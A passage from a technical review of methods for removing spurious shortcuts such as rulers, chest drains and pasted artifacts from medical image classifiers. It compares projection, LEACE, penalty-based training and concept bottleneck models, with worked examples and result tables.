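Bareeva and colleagues therefore proposed reactive correction, which applies the projection only when an image meets a condition. The network first processes the image as usual. If the condition is met, the later layers run again on the corrected activation. The researchers list five possible conditions:

- The network predicts a class linked to the artifact.
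- A detector finds the artifact in the image.
- The artifact contributes to the prediction, according to a relevance method.
- The image falls into a group that people have already identified as relying on a shortcut, for instance with PCX.
- An expert looks at the explanation and decides that a correction is necessary.

They tested the first two conditions separately and together. The condition on the predicted class also suits concepts such as chest drains, which are valid evidence for one output but misleading for another.

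The experiments with artificial birds show how the choice of condition matters. In the first experiment, a green box caused a ResNet18 to misclassify class 0 birds as class 1. Projection raised its accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 100%, but reduced it on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%. The F1 scores match those of a network that predicts class 0 for every bird. Such a network would score 100% on the test images with a box, because all of those birds belonged to class 0.

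Applying the correction only when the network predicted class 1 made no difference. Every correctly recognised class 1 bird met this condition, and the correction pushed it into class 0 because the box's direction overlapped with the features of class 1. Applying the correction only when a detector found the box returned accuracy on clean images to 97.6%, and accuracy on images with the box was 97.0%.

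The second experiment had ten classes of birds and ten artifacts, all linked to class 0. Suppressing all ten artifacts reduced clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6% for the ResNet18 and from 91.8% to 4.6% for a VGG16, both worse than guessing. With reactive correction using both conditions combined, the two networks kept their original clean accuracy. The clean accuracy of an EfficientNet-B0 fell only from 86.6% to 83.4%, but its accuracy on images with the artifacts fell from 97.0% to 1.5%.

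For skin images, the researchers linked moles to band-aids and skin markers, and benign keratosis to skin markers and reflections. They tested the networks on the original clean images and on a second set with a reflection pasted into every image. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network | Clean: none | Clean: P-ClArC | Clean: both conditions | Reflection: none | Reflection: P-ClArC | Reflection: class condition | Reflection: both conditions |
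|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 50.3 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 63.0 |

The combined conditions restored nearly all the accuracy on clean images. They helped much less on images with reflections, where they did not help the ResNet18 at all. For two of the three networks, correcting every image with a reflection was worse than correcting none, so projection did more harm than good even when the artifact was present.

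### What reactive correction leaves unrepaired

Pahde and colleagues found the same division on their datasets. Reactive correction restored accuracy on clean images to within 0.01 of its original value for both networks on all three datasets, but its accuracy on biased images was never more than 0.01 higher than that of ordinary P-ClArC. On ISIC2019, the VGG16 with reactive correction had an accuracy of 0.84 on clean images and 0.59 on images with the black circle, and the ResNet50 had 0.87 and 0.60.

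An image that meets the condition gets the same projection as before, with the same overlap and the same loss of valid features. All the remaining damage therefore falls on patients whose images contain the artifact, and an average over all patients can hide it. If one image in ten had the black circle, the VGG16's overall accuracy would be about 0.82, compared with 0.85 on images without circles before the correction. A developer would have to report accuracy separately for patients with and without the artifact in their images.

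The artifact detector also introduces errors. To detect reflections for the VGG16, Bareeva and colleagues used a linear classifier that was 93.4% accurate on held-out images. When every test image had a reflection, correcting all of them gave the VGG16 an accuracy of 56.8%, but correcting only those the detector flagged gave 27.6%. If the flagged images gained as much from correction as the average image, the detector flagged only about a fifth of the test images.

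Two things probably explain why the detector's 93.4% accuracy did not predict this. The detector learned from natural reflections, but the test images had pasted ones. Its examples also included up to five images without the artifact for each image with it. At a five-to-one ratio, a detector that made all its errors on images with artifacts could be 93.4% accurate and still miss 40% of them. The share of artifacts that a detector finds is more informative here than its accuracy.

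When the detector misses an artifact, the network can still use the original shortcut. A developer can reduce these misses by lowering the detector's threshold, but the detector will then flag more clean images, and the projection can damage valid features in them. The right threshold depends on how harmful the projection is, which differed greatly between networks.

### The argument that probes remove the wrong features

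P-ClArC removes one direction per artifact, but a new probe may still detect the artifact from the remaining activations. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a linear probe for the concept, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats until a new linear probe can no longer detect the concept.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this procedure damages valid features even under ideal conditions. Their argument has four premises:

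1. The layer separates the concept from the task perfectly, with some numbers that depend only on the concept and others that depend only on the task.
2. The concept's own numbers are enough to predict it without error, using a straight boundary.
3. Among the images closest to that boundary, the task's numbers also separate images with the concept from those without it.
4. The probe chooses the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest image.

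They prove from these premises that the probe will also use the numbers for the task, although this doesn't make it more accurate. A simple example has four training images and a layer with one number for rulers and one for malignancy.

| Training image | Ruler number | Malignancy number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler, malignant | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ruler, benign | 3 | -1 | 2 |
| No ruler, benign | -1 | -1 | -2 |
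| No ruler, malignant | -3 | 1 | -2 |

The ruler number alone identifies the rulers perfectly, and rulers are equally common with both diagnoses. But a probe that uses only this number has a margin of 1, while one that uses the sum has a margin of 1.41 ($2/\sqrt{2}$). Maximizing the margin therefore gives the direction (1, 1), 45 degrees from the true one.

Removing this direction changes the malignancy number $m$ to $(m - r)/2$, where $r$ is the ruler number. Suppose a classifier ignores rulers and calls a lesion malignant when $m$ is positive. A malignant lesion with $m = 1$ and a prominent ruler, $r = 3$, now gets a malignancy number of -1, and the classifier calls it benign. The correction has made the classifier depend on rulers. Further rounds cannot undo this mixing, because each new probe removes another direction, and after enough rounds nothing useful is left.

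Ordinary networks do not satisfy these premises exactly, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on text classifiers without assuming them. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so it could not have learned to use the concept, and INLP should not have changed its predictions. In an artificial task, accuracy fell to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, at every level of correlation between concept and label. On a standard dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy fell to the guessing rate whenever there was any correlation.

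Stopping the correction early did not solve the problem. In one artificial dataset, the correction was stopped when accuracy began to drop. Changing the concept in a sentence then changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the correction.

These results also weaken removal as a test of whether a network uses a concept, because removing the concept lowered performance even though the networks did not use it.

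Kumar and colleagues expect all probe-based methods to fail in similar ways. They recommend applying a removal method to a classifier known to be free of the shortcut and checking that the classifier does not start to use the concept. Pahde and colleagues had suitable networks, trained without the inserted artifacts, but they report no such test of P-ClArC.

### Removing less with LEACE and SpuFix

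Part of the argument depends on the widest-margin probe and on repeated removal, and a method can avoid both. In the table of four images, those with a ruler average (2, 0) and those without one average (-2, 0), so the Pattern-CAV points in the true direction, (1, 0), and projecting it out changes only the ruler number.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that this difference between averages is all that a method needs to remove. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at detecting a concept if and only if the average activation is the same with and without it. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a single artifact, the formula reduces to

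$$a' = a - h\,\frac{h \cdot \Sigma^{-1}(a - \bar{a})}{h \cdot \Sigma^{-1} h}$$

where $h$ is the Pattern-CAV, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation of all images, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the layer vary together. The fraction estimates how strongly the artifact is present, taking into account what the other numbers explain. The formula then subtracts that amount along $h$.

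In the earlier example of rulers and skin tone, neuron one responded to both, neuron two responded only to skin tone, and the true ruler direction was (1, 0).

| Image | Original | After P-ClArC | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ruler, skin tone 1 | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| No ruler, skin tone 2 | (2, 2) | (1.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) |
| Ruler, skin tone 1 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Ruler, skin tone 2 | (3, 2) | (1.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) |

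After either correction, images with and without a ruler are identical. P-ClArC erases everything in neuron one, including the skin tone, although its CAV is exactly right. LEACE uses neuron two to work out how much of neuron one's value comes from skin tone, and keeps that part. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out a direction is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations. Here the two neurons are correlated, so the results differ.

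Belrose and colleagues agree with Kumar and colleagues about INLP. When they erased grammatical categories from one layer of the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 of the layer's 768 dimensions, whereas LEACE removed 17. After INLP, a probe could still predict the categories more accurately than always guessing the most common one. In another test, they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

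LEACE prevents only linear classifiers from detecting an artifact, so the later layers of a network, which are usually nonlinear, may still detect it. For example, if an artifact raised an activation by 1 in half the images and lowered it by 1 in the other half, the average would not change, but a later layer could detect the artifact from the activation's distance to zero. LEACE also has to estimate the covariance matrix, which is difficult with few images and many neurons.

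SpuFix, described in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), limits the damage differently. It splits a layer's contribution to each class score into components, and people identify the ones that represent a misleading feature. SpuFix sets such a component's contribution to zero only when it would raise the score for its class. Images without the feature therefore change little, and a feature can stay valid for other classes. The rule would miss an artifact that only lowers a score, as a coloured patch might in a network with a single output for melanoma.

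On everyday photographs, the method improved a ResNet50's ability to distinguish pictures of an object from pictures showing only a feature that often accompanies it. The average AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6%. Some of the new errors were on test images in which cropping had removed the object, so the original network could have classified them correctly only by using the shortcut.

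These results are promising, but neither method has been compared with P-ClArC on the medical artifacts. Pahde and colleagues describe both methods in their review of correction methods but report results only for projection and training with penalties.

### Erasing an artifact that is correlated with the disease

LEACE avoids the problem with widest-margin probes, but not the one caused by a real correlation between artifact and diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method can avoid this second problem if the goal is to make the artifact undetectable across all patients. The paper is about privacy, specifically how hospitals could share a network's activations for diagnosis without revealing who has had a chest drain, but the proof applies equally to shortcuts.

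One study used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Of the 1,423 images with a drain, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a classifier ignores drains and scores every image with a collapsed lung 1 and every other image 0. Its average score is then 0.88 for images with a drain and 0.11 for images without one. The score can therefore be used to guess which images show a drain, so a method that erases all information about drains must remove this difference.

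One way to equalize the average scores of images with and without a drain is to subtract 0.77 from the score of every image with a drain. A collapsed lung then scores 1 without a drain but only 0.23 with one, so the drain becomes evidence against the disease. Another way is to lower only the score of a collapsed lung with a drain, to about 0.12, so that both groups average 0.11. With any method, a linear score that still separates the diagnoses on average must give patients with the same diagnosis different average scores depending on whether they have a drain. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE designed to preserve the diagnostic signal, has the same limitation.

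The experiments confirmed that after LEACE, drains remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, and diagnosis became less accurate. He and colleagues therefore developed TC-LEACE, which makes the averages with and without a drain equal within each diagnosis but allows them to differ overall. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE. Fitting TC-LEACE requires labels for both drain and diagnosis, but it can then be applied to new patients without either label.

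This is also a better goal for removing a shortcut, because a classifier should give two patients with the same disease the same score whether or not they have a drain. But it requires examples of every combination of disease and artifact. The original ISIC archive has no malignant lesions with coloured patches, so a developer could not calculate how a patch changes the activation for a malignant lesion, and would have to assume that the effect is the same as for benign lesions or create edited images.

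### Why editing cannot teach the valid evidence

Even perfect removal of an artifact leaves the network with weights it learned while relying on that artifact. Suppose a network computes its melanoma score as 4 times the evidence for a black circle plus the evidence in the lesion, and reports melanoma when the score is above 2. A melanoma with a circle (evidence 1) and lesion evidence of 1.5 scores 5.5. With the circle removed, it scores 1.5 and the network misses it. Training could raise the weight on the lesion evidence from 1 to 2, which would bring the score to 3. Projection only changes activations, so it cannot raise that weight or add a medical feature that the earlier layers never learned to compute.

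After P-ClArC, the VGG16's accuracy on biased skin images was only 0.58, compared with 0.73 when the same network was trained with masks. Pahde and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to collateral damage to valid features. The comparison does not isolate that cause, however, because 21% of the relevance still lay on the artifact after projection, compared with 5% to 9% after training with masks. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from a shortcut that the projection did not fully remove, and others from collateral damage.

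Retraining only the last layer after the removal is a compromise, but it can bring the bias back. Belrose and colleagues tried this with the biographies. Their classifier recognised the professions of men and women at different rates, and erasing gender had reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the corrected activations raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158. Nothing in the refitting kept the classifier from using whatever traces of gender remained, so a developer who retrains also has to penalise the network for using the artifact.

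## Training a classifier against or through concepts

A developer can use concepts to change what the network learns during training, instead of editing its activations. One approach penalises the network for using a bad concept, such as a ruler, while another encourages it to represent good concepts, such as the lesions that define a disease. A concept bottleneck model computes every diagnosis from the scores of named concepts.

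### Penalising sensitivity to an artifact

RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation), which Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) introduced in *From Hope to Safety*, penalises the same sensitivity that TCAV measures. It trains the network further with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \Big( \sum_k m_k S_k(x) \Big)^2, \qquad S_k(x) = \nabla f_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $v$ is the artifact's CAV, and $S_k(x)$ is the TCAV sensitivity of the score for class $k$, which $f_k$ computes from the activation. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $m_k$ determines which classes it covers. If the melanoma score rises by 3 for each unit of "ruler", and $m_k$ is 1 for melanoma and 0 for every other class, the penalty is $9\lambda$.

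Setting every $m_k$ to 1 would cover all classes but let opposite effects cancel. If rulers raised the melanoma score by 3 and lowered the mole score by 3, the sum and the penalty would both be zero. Dreyer and colleagues instead set each $m_k$ to 1 or -1 at random for every image. The penalty in this example is then 0 half the time and $36\lambda$ the other half, so training still reduces both effects.

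The class-specific penalty suits concepts such as chest drains, which are valid evidence for only some outputs. Dreyer and colleagues tested it with a timestamp on photographs of tench, a type of fish. Projecting out the timestamp lowered a VGG16's accuracy on classes with related features, such as "digital clock", whereas applying the penalty only to the tench score preserved that accuracy.

Training can also compensate for some of the damage that projection causes. In the earlier example of rulers and dark streaks, a streak signal of 10 added (6, 8) to the activation, and projection reduced the signal to 6.4. Suppose the melanoma score weights the two components by 0.6 and 0.8. The penalty pushes the first weight toward zero, which by itself would also reduce the signal to 6.4. But the classification loss can raise the second weight to 1.25, which restores the signal to 10.

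This works only if the remaining features contain enough medical evidence. The layers up to the CAV must stay fixed during training, or the CAV might no longer represent the artifact. The later layers can therefore give existing features more weight, but the earlier layers cannot learn new ones.

The method needs only a yes-or-no label for the artifact in each image, so it can correct a brightness shift, which training with image masks (RRR) cannot. It added about 20% to the training time of a VGG16, compared with 73% for RRR.

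### How well the penalty worked

Dreyer and colleagues brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also hid a message in the last bits of the pixel values of 8% to 12.5% of melanoma images, a change that people can hardly see. They then corrected a VGG16, a ResNet18 and an EfficientNet-B0 on each dataset. Accuracy on biased images rose by 13 to 28 percentage points, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 5.5. In all six cases, RR-ClArC did better on biased images than projection, RRR, or training with the artifact's direction added to every activation.

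Pahde and colleagues later tested RR-ClArC on the same three inserted artifacts as projection.

| Network and dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Biased, before | Biased, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ISIC2019 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| ResNet50, HyperKvasir | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| ResNet50, CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| VGG16, ISIC2019 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
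| VGG16, HyperKvasir | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| VGG16, CheXpert | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

For the ResNet50, these are the best accuracies on biased images of any method in the study, and accuracy on clean images barely drops. Pahde and colleagues write that RR-ClArC outperformed the other methods on every dataset and measure for this network, but their figures contain exceptions. For example, RR-ClArC left 34% of the relevance on the timestamp, while projection left 18%.

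The VGG16 result on ISIC2019 is much weaker. Biased accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.73 when the same network was trained with true image masks, and 28% of the relevance still lay on the circle, compared with 5% with masks. The method also barely improved the biased accuracy of a vision transformer.

The number of layers after the CAV may partly explain the difference between the two convolutional networks. Like RRR, this penalty constrains a derivative, which describes only the effect of small changes. But if a single linear layer follows the CAV, the sensitivity is the same everywhere, so reducing it to zero also removes the effect of large changes. A ResNet50 has one such layer after its last convolutional block, while a VGG16 has three layers with nonlinear steps between them. This would matter if the CAVs came from the end of the convolutional part, where Dreyer and colleagues fitted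 theirs. The number of layers can't be the whole explanation, because the VGG16 recovered almost completely on the other two datasets.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

A stronger penalty improves accuracy on biased images only up to a point. Dreyer and colleagues found that overall accuracy falls again beyond that point. They expect this over-correction when the CAV is inaccurate or the artifact overlaps with useful features, because the penalty then discourages the network from using medical evidence. CAV quality had a large effect in their VGG16 experiments, where Pattern-CAVs gave higher accuracy on biased images than classifier CAVs.

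A developer can't simply reuse a penalty strength that worked elsewhere. For the same ResNet50 design, Pahde and colleagues used validation images to choose $\lambda = 10^9$ on HyperKvasir and $5 \times 10^{12}$ on CheXpert. Choosing well requires validation images that break the link between artifact and diagnosis, since otherwise using no penalty may appear best.

### Adversarial training and race

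RR-ClArC discourages a network from using a concept, while adversarial training tries to stop the network from encoding it. Correa, Jeong and colleagues (2021) describe a version for reducing racial disparities in *Two-step adversarial debiasing with partial learning*. Their network has a shared set of layers followed by two branches, one that predicts the diagnosis and one that predicts the patient's race. Training alternates between two steps:

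1. Update the network to improve both predictions.
2. Reverse the sign of the race branch's gradient, so that the update makes race harder to predict.

Retraining every layer this way can make the diagnosis less accurate, so the researchers retrained only some. To choose which, they removed a tenth of the filters in a layer and measured how much worse the network became at predicting race and the diagnosis.

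The disparity ratio is the share of true cases the network found in a racial group divided by the share it found in White patients. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 counts as fair by a common rule. On chest X-rays, the ratio for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 1.33 to 1.11, while the AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.883.

On mammograms, where the task was to classify breast density, the ratio for Asian patients in the low-density classes fell from 3.37 to 1.67, which is still far from fair. The correction also reduced the share of cases in the least dense class that the network found across all patients, from 86% to 68%, a drop that the average results obscure. Breast density varies between racial groups, so removing information about race can also remove information about density.

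Correa, Pahwa and colleagues added CAVs to this approach in *Efficient adversarial debiasing with concept activation vector* (2024). They used the CAVs to identify the convolutional layers that had learned race, then retrained the network only up to those layers. RR-ClArC instead uses the CAV as the direction that its penalty acts on.

On chest X-rays from outside the training data, the corrected networks had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.57 for the uncorrected networks and 0.81 for networks retrained in the usual way. On mammograms from a mainly Hispanic population, the average AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.86. These gains are large, but they measure how well the networks transfer to new patients, not whether they treat racial groups equally. The uncorrected chest networks did little better than guessing, so the outside X-rays may also have differed from the training data in something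 other than race, such as the scanner.

A layer chosen this way may encode race even though the diagnosis does not depend on it, which is the problem Glocker and colleagues identified. Adversarial training may then remove harmless information, along with any medical features that overlap with it.

### Encouraging the network to represent lesions

LCRReg, a method from Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, doesn't require the developer to know the artifact. It uses CAVs for relevant medical concepts and trains the network to keep its activations close to them. In its main version, the added penalty is

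$$L_{\text{concept}} = 1 - \cos\big(a(x), \hat{a}(x)\big)$$

where $\hat{a}(x)$ is the part of the activation that lies within the space spanned by the concepts' CAVs. Suppose there is only one concept, with the direction (1, 0). An activation of (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a cosine of 0.6, so the penalty is 0.4. An activation of (4, 3) has a penalty of only 0.2.

The concept examples have to separate lesions from everything that tends to accompany them. For diabetic retinopathy, Corbetta and colleagues used microaneurysms, small bulges in retinal blood vessels that mark the start of the disease. They cut these lesions out of annotated images and pasted them onto images of healthy retinas. They made counterexamples by pasting in healthy tissue the same way, so both groups contained visible patches and differed mainly in the lesions. They created 128 pairs. The main training images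 needed no concept labels.

The first test of LCRReg used artificial images in which a network had to detect squares. Every square in the 300 training images had diagonal stripes, but the squares in the test images did not. LCRReg improved accuracy on the test images, both in this task and in harder versions with several shapes or classes.

For the retinal test, they added artificial markers at five levels of correlation with the diagnosis, from none to complete. They then switched the markers between healthy and diseased test images. They compared LCRReg with a plain network and with PCBM-h, a post-hoc concept bottleneck. PCBM-h predicts the diagnosis from an existing network's scores along several CAVs, then fits a second model to the activations to capture what those scores miss.

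The results depended heavily on the choice of settings. When the researchers tuned each method on validation images with the same correlation as the training data, LCRReg helped very little, because the tuning selected settings that let the network use the markers. Only PCBM-h remained accurate as the correlation grew, but it also failed when the correlation was complete. When the researchers then reused the settings from the artificial pictures, with a much stronger penalty, LCRReg outperformed the baselines on images with switched markers, and combining it with PCBM-h helped a little more.

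The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, for four networks trained with a complete correlation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, so guessing gives 50%.

| Network | Switched markers: plain | Switched markers: LCRReg | No markers: plain | No markers: LCRReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.8 | 31.5 | 75.3 | 80.1 |
| ResNet152 | 14.6 | 16.8 | 84.8 | 82.3 |
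| DenseNet121 | 43.7 | 65.7 | 88.9 | 85.3 |
| InceptionV3 | 18.0 | 49.1 | 79.7 | 66.3 |

LCRReg reduced reliance on the markers but did not eliminate it. Two of the four networks still scored far below 50% with switched markers, so they mostly followed the markers. The InceptionV3 network also lost 13 percentage points on images without markers. None of the improvements was statistically significant for an individual network.

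This limited success is understandable, because the penalty doesn't prevent the network from using the marker. The network could keep both parts of the loss small by learning to represent the marker in the direction that originally stood for microaneurysms. Corbetta and colleagues recognise this risk and tried to prevent it by training on the diagnosis and the concepts in separate stages, but this performed significantly worse than training on both together.

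Calculating the CAVs only once, at the start of training, may add to the problem. This gave the best results because frequent updates made training unstable. But the network's earlier layers kept changing, so the original CAVs could gradually stop representing the lesion. RR-ClArC avoids this by keeping those layers fixed.

LCRReg also gave small gains on retinal images from five other collections without added markers. Average balanced accuracy was 57.2% for the plain network, 58.3% with LCRReg, 59.8% with PCBM-h and 61.2% with both. All four had scored about 95% or more on images from the original collection, so most of the drop in accuracy on new data remained.

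### Forcing every diagnosis through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first predicts a score for each concept on a list, and the second, usually a linear layer, computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. For example, one might grade arthritis in a knee X-ray from the width of the joint space and the presence of bone spurs. A doctor can see which scores led to the grade and change any that are wrong. Even if "ruler" is not on the list, a ruler in the image could still affect the diagnosis by changing the scores of the listed concepts.

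A classifier that predicts a diagnosis only from concept scores can still use information outside its concept list, because a score may carry more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose benign lesions with an irregular border score 0.8 for "irregular border", malignant ones score 0.9, and all smooth lesions score 0.1. A person would read both 0.8 and 0.9 as "irregular", but the final layer can separate benign from malignant irregular lesions with a threshold of 0.85. The difference between the two scores might come from a ruler in the image, or from a valid feature missing from the list.

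*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reviews the causes of leakage. One cause is training the concept predictor and the diagnosis classifier together, because the diagnosis loss then rewards the concept predictor for adding useful information to the concept scores. Another is a concept list too short to cover all the evidence for the diagnosis. Some models therefore add unnamed concepts or a direct path from the image to the diagnosis. This reduces the incentive to put extra information in the named scores, but the model can then use a shortcut through these additions.

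The residual model in PCBM-h is such a path. Corbetta and colleagues found that without it, the bottleneck did not perform significantly better than guessing on retinal images. The diagnosis depended heavily on information outside the named concepts, so those concepts alone can't explain PCBM-h's robustness.

### When the concept predictor learns the shortcut

A shortcut can also affect a concept score even when no information about the diagnosis leaks into it. Suppose dermatologists place rulers mainly beside lesions with irregular borders. A model trained to recognise irregular borders could learn to detect rulers, and would then give a smooth mole beside a ruler a high score for "irregular border". The diagnosis would be wrong even if the final layer correctly treated irregular borders as evidence of melanoma.

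This is harder to notice than an ordinary shortcut because the explanation names a legitimate medical sign. Training the two parts separately would not prevent it, since the false link is between the ruler and the concept label. High concept accuracy would not rule it out either if the test images contained the same link.

Sinha and Zhang describe evidence that concept predictors rely on the wrong parts of an image. In one study, heatmaps for individual concepts highlighted the background as well as the concept. In another, researchers covered the part of the image that contained a concept, and the models still produced scores for it. A developer could run a similar test by adding a ruler to images of smooth moles and measuring whether the score for "irregular border" rises.

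### Correcting a concept by hand

A doctor who notices a wrong concept score can replace it. Suppose a model computes a melanoma score as 3 times "irregular border" plus 2 times "blue-white veil", and reports melanoma when the score is above 2. A smooth mole beside a ruler gets 0.9 for "irregular border" and 0.1 for "blue-white veil", so its melanoma score is 2.9. If the doctor changes the border score to 0, the melanoma score falls to 0.2 and the diagnosis becomes benign.

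This corrects the diagnosis for only one patient. Neither part of the model has changed, so it will make the same mistake with the next smooth mole beside a ruler. The doctor also has to notice the mistake, and has no score to change if the missing evidence isn't on the list.

Because of leakage, correcting a concept score can make a correct diagnosis wrong. In the earlier example, the final layer used a threshold of 0.85 to separate benign from malignant lesions with irregular borders. Suppose the model overlooks a benign lesion's irregular border and gives the border a score of 0.1, so the diagnosis is correct by luck. If the doctor corrects the score to 1, the model classifies the lesion as malignant.

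### Removing concepts and retraining the model

A developer can instead delete a concept from the model for all patients. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) identifies two ways this can fail. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, or the model may have depended so heavily on the deleted concept that it performs badly without it.

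They propose retraining the model with a method called CBDebug. It first uses the model's own scores for the unwanted concepts to estimate how strongly each training image shows them. It then gives each image a weight

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

To find $\eta$, the method shuffles the diagnoses between images, which breaks their link with the unwanted concepts. It then trains a small model to distinguish the shuffled pairs of concept scores and diagnoses from the real ones, and $\eta$ is the model's estimated probability that a pair is shuffled.

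Suppose 40% of the images show a melanoma with a ruler, 40% show neither, 10% show only a melanoma and 10% show only a ruler. After shuffling, each combination makes up 25%. A melanoma with a ruler therefore gets a weight of 25/40, or 0.625, and one without a ruler gets 25/10, or 2.5. With these weights, rulers no longer predict melanoma. The method then blends pictures of unwanted concepts into some training images, mainly those with low weights, without changing their diagnoses.

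Enouen and Galhotra tested this on ISIC skin images with a post-hoc bottleneck built on a medical vision-language model. They used a language model to select which concepts to remove. The table shows the average AUC and standard deviation, in percent, over three runs.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original bottleneck model | 39.3 ± 3.7 |
| Concepts removed | 41.7 ± 16.9 |
| Concepts removed, then ordinary retraining | 37.7 ± 5.9 |
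| Weighted images only | 52.6 ± 5.2 |
| Blended images only | 18.6 ± 8.1 |
| CBDebug | 58.0 ± 11.6 |

The original model ranked lesions worse than guessing, so naming its concepts had not protected it from bias. Removing the bad concepts barely helped on average, and the results varied widely between runs. CBDebug raised the AUC by almost 19 points to 58%, which is still far too low for medical use and, given the variation between runs, not clearly better than guessing.

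An experiment with bird photographs shows how a removed shortcut can return. The original model recognised waterbirds partly by the concepts "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake". After people removed the background concepts and the researchers retrained the model in the ordinary way, "water" became one of its most important concepts. When the researchers used CBDebug instead, the five most important concepts for waterbirds all described the bird's body.

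CBDebug still depends on someone recognising the unwanted concept by its name. If rulers raised the score for "irregular border", a dermatologist would have good reason to keep that concept. Retraining the post-hoc bottleneck also changes only the final layer, so it could give "irregular border" less weight, but the score would still respond to rulers.

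## Testing whether the shortcut is gone

Pahde and colleagues corrected three vision transformers with RR-ClArC, which penalises a network's sensitivity to an artifact's CAV. The penalty reduced the measured sensitivity to 0.00 on all three datasets, but the transformers still misclassified most of the biased images.

| Dataset and artifact | Sensitivity, before | Sensitivity, after | Biased accuracy, before | Biased accuracy, after |
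|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, black circle | 1.47 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| HyperKvasir, timestamp | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| CheXpert, brightness | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Accuracy on clean images did not change either. A developer who checked only clean accuracy and sensitivity would have concluded that the correction worked perfectly.

Zero sensitivity means only that small movements in one estimated direction no longer change the class score. Adding the artifact to an image may move the activation in a different direction, so the prediction may still change. A network whose predictions stay the same may also be wrong. For example, a network that labels every image "mole" gives the same answer with and without a ruler but misses every melanoma.

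Dreyer and colleagues obtained a milder version of this result when they used projection (P-ClArC) on a ResNet18 that had learned a message hidden in melanoma images. Before the correction, its accuracy was 81.8% on clean images and 56.8% on biased ones. Afterwards, it was 60.8% on clean images and 59.9% on biased ones. The gap almost disappeared, but mainly because the network had become much worse at diagnosing clean images.

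### Why zero sensitivity left the shortcut in place

Pahde and colleagues do not explain the result for the transformers, but they do mention a related difficulty. Neurons in a transformer's last layer can have negative as well as positive activations, so the size of an activation does not indicate how much of a concept is present. They also warn that CAVs in general can be inaccurate or come from an unsuitable layer.

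The other corrections suggest that the CAVs were the problem. P-ClArC, which also relies on a CAV, left biased accuracy at 0.30, 0.43 and 0.32. Training with true image masks (RRR), which doesn't use a CAV, raised it to 0.59 for the black circle and 0.54 for the timestamp. Yet sensitivity after RRR was 0.24 and 0.14, so the networks with more remaining sensitivity were more accurate.

For example, suppose the last layer computes the melanoma score from two numbers, with weights of 3 and 1. The CAV for the black circle is (1, 0), but adding a circle raises both numbers by 2, so the score rises by 8. The penalty reduces the first weight to 0, which makes the sensitivity along the CAV zero, but a circle still raises the score by 2 through the second number. Because circles still predict melanoma in the training images, the classification loss can push the second weight up to 4, which restores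 the original effect of 8.

The penalties for the transformers were also very weak. Pahde and colleagues used validation images to choose the RR-ClArC strengths, which were 10 or 50 for the transformers and at least a billion for the other image networks. The weak penalties probably aren't the main cause, because they still brought the sensitivity to zero, and a stronger penalty on the same direction would have had little left to remove.

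Transformers may simply depend more on shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) reports that, of three types of network tested on small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, transformers relied most on inserted shortcuts and convolutional networks least. Among the uncorrected networks that Pahde and colleagues tested, transformers were indeed the least accurate on biased HyperKvasir and CheXpert images. But a strong shortcut alone would not explain why the sensitivity disappeared while the errors remained.

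### What the TCAV score leaves out

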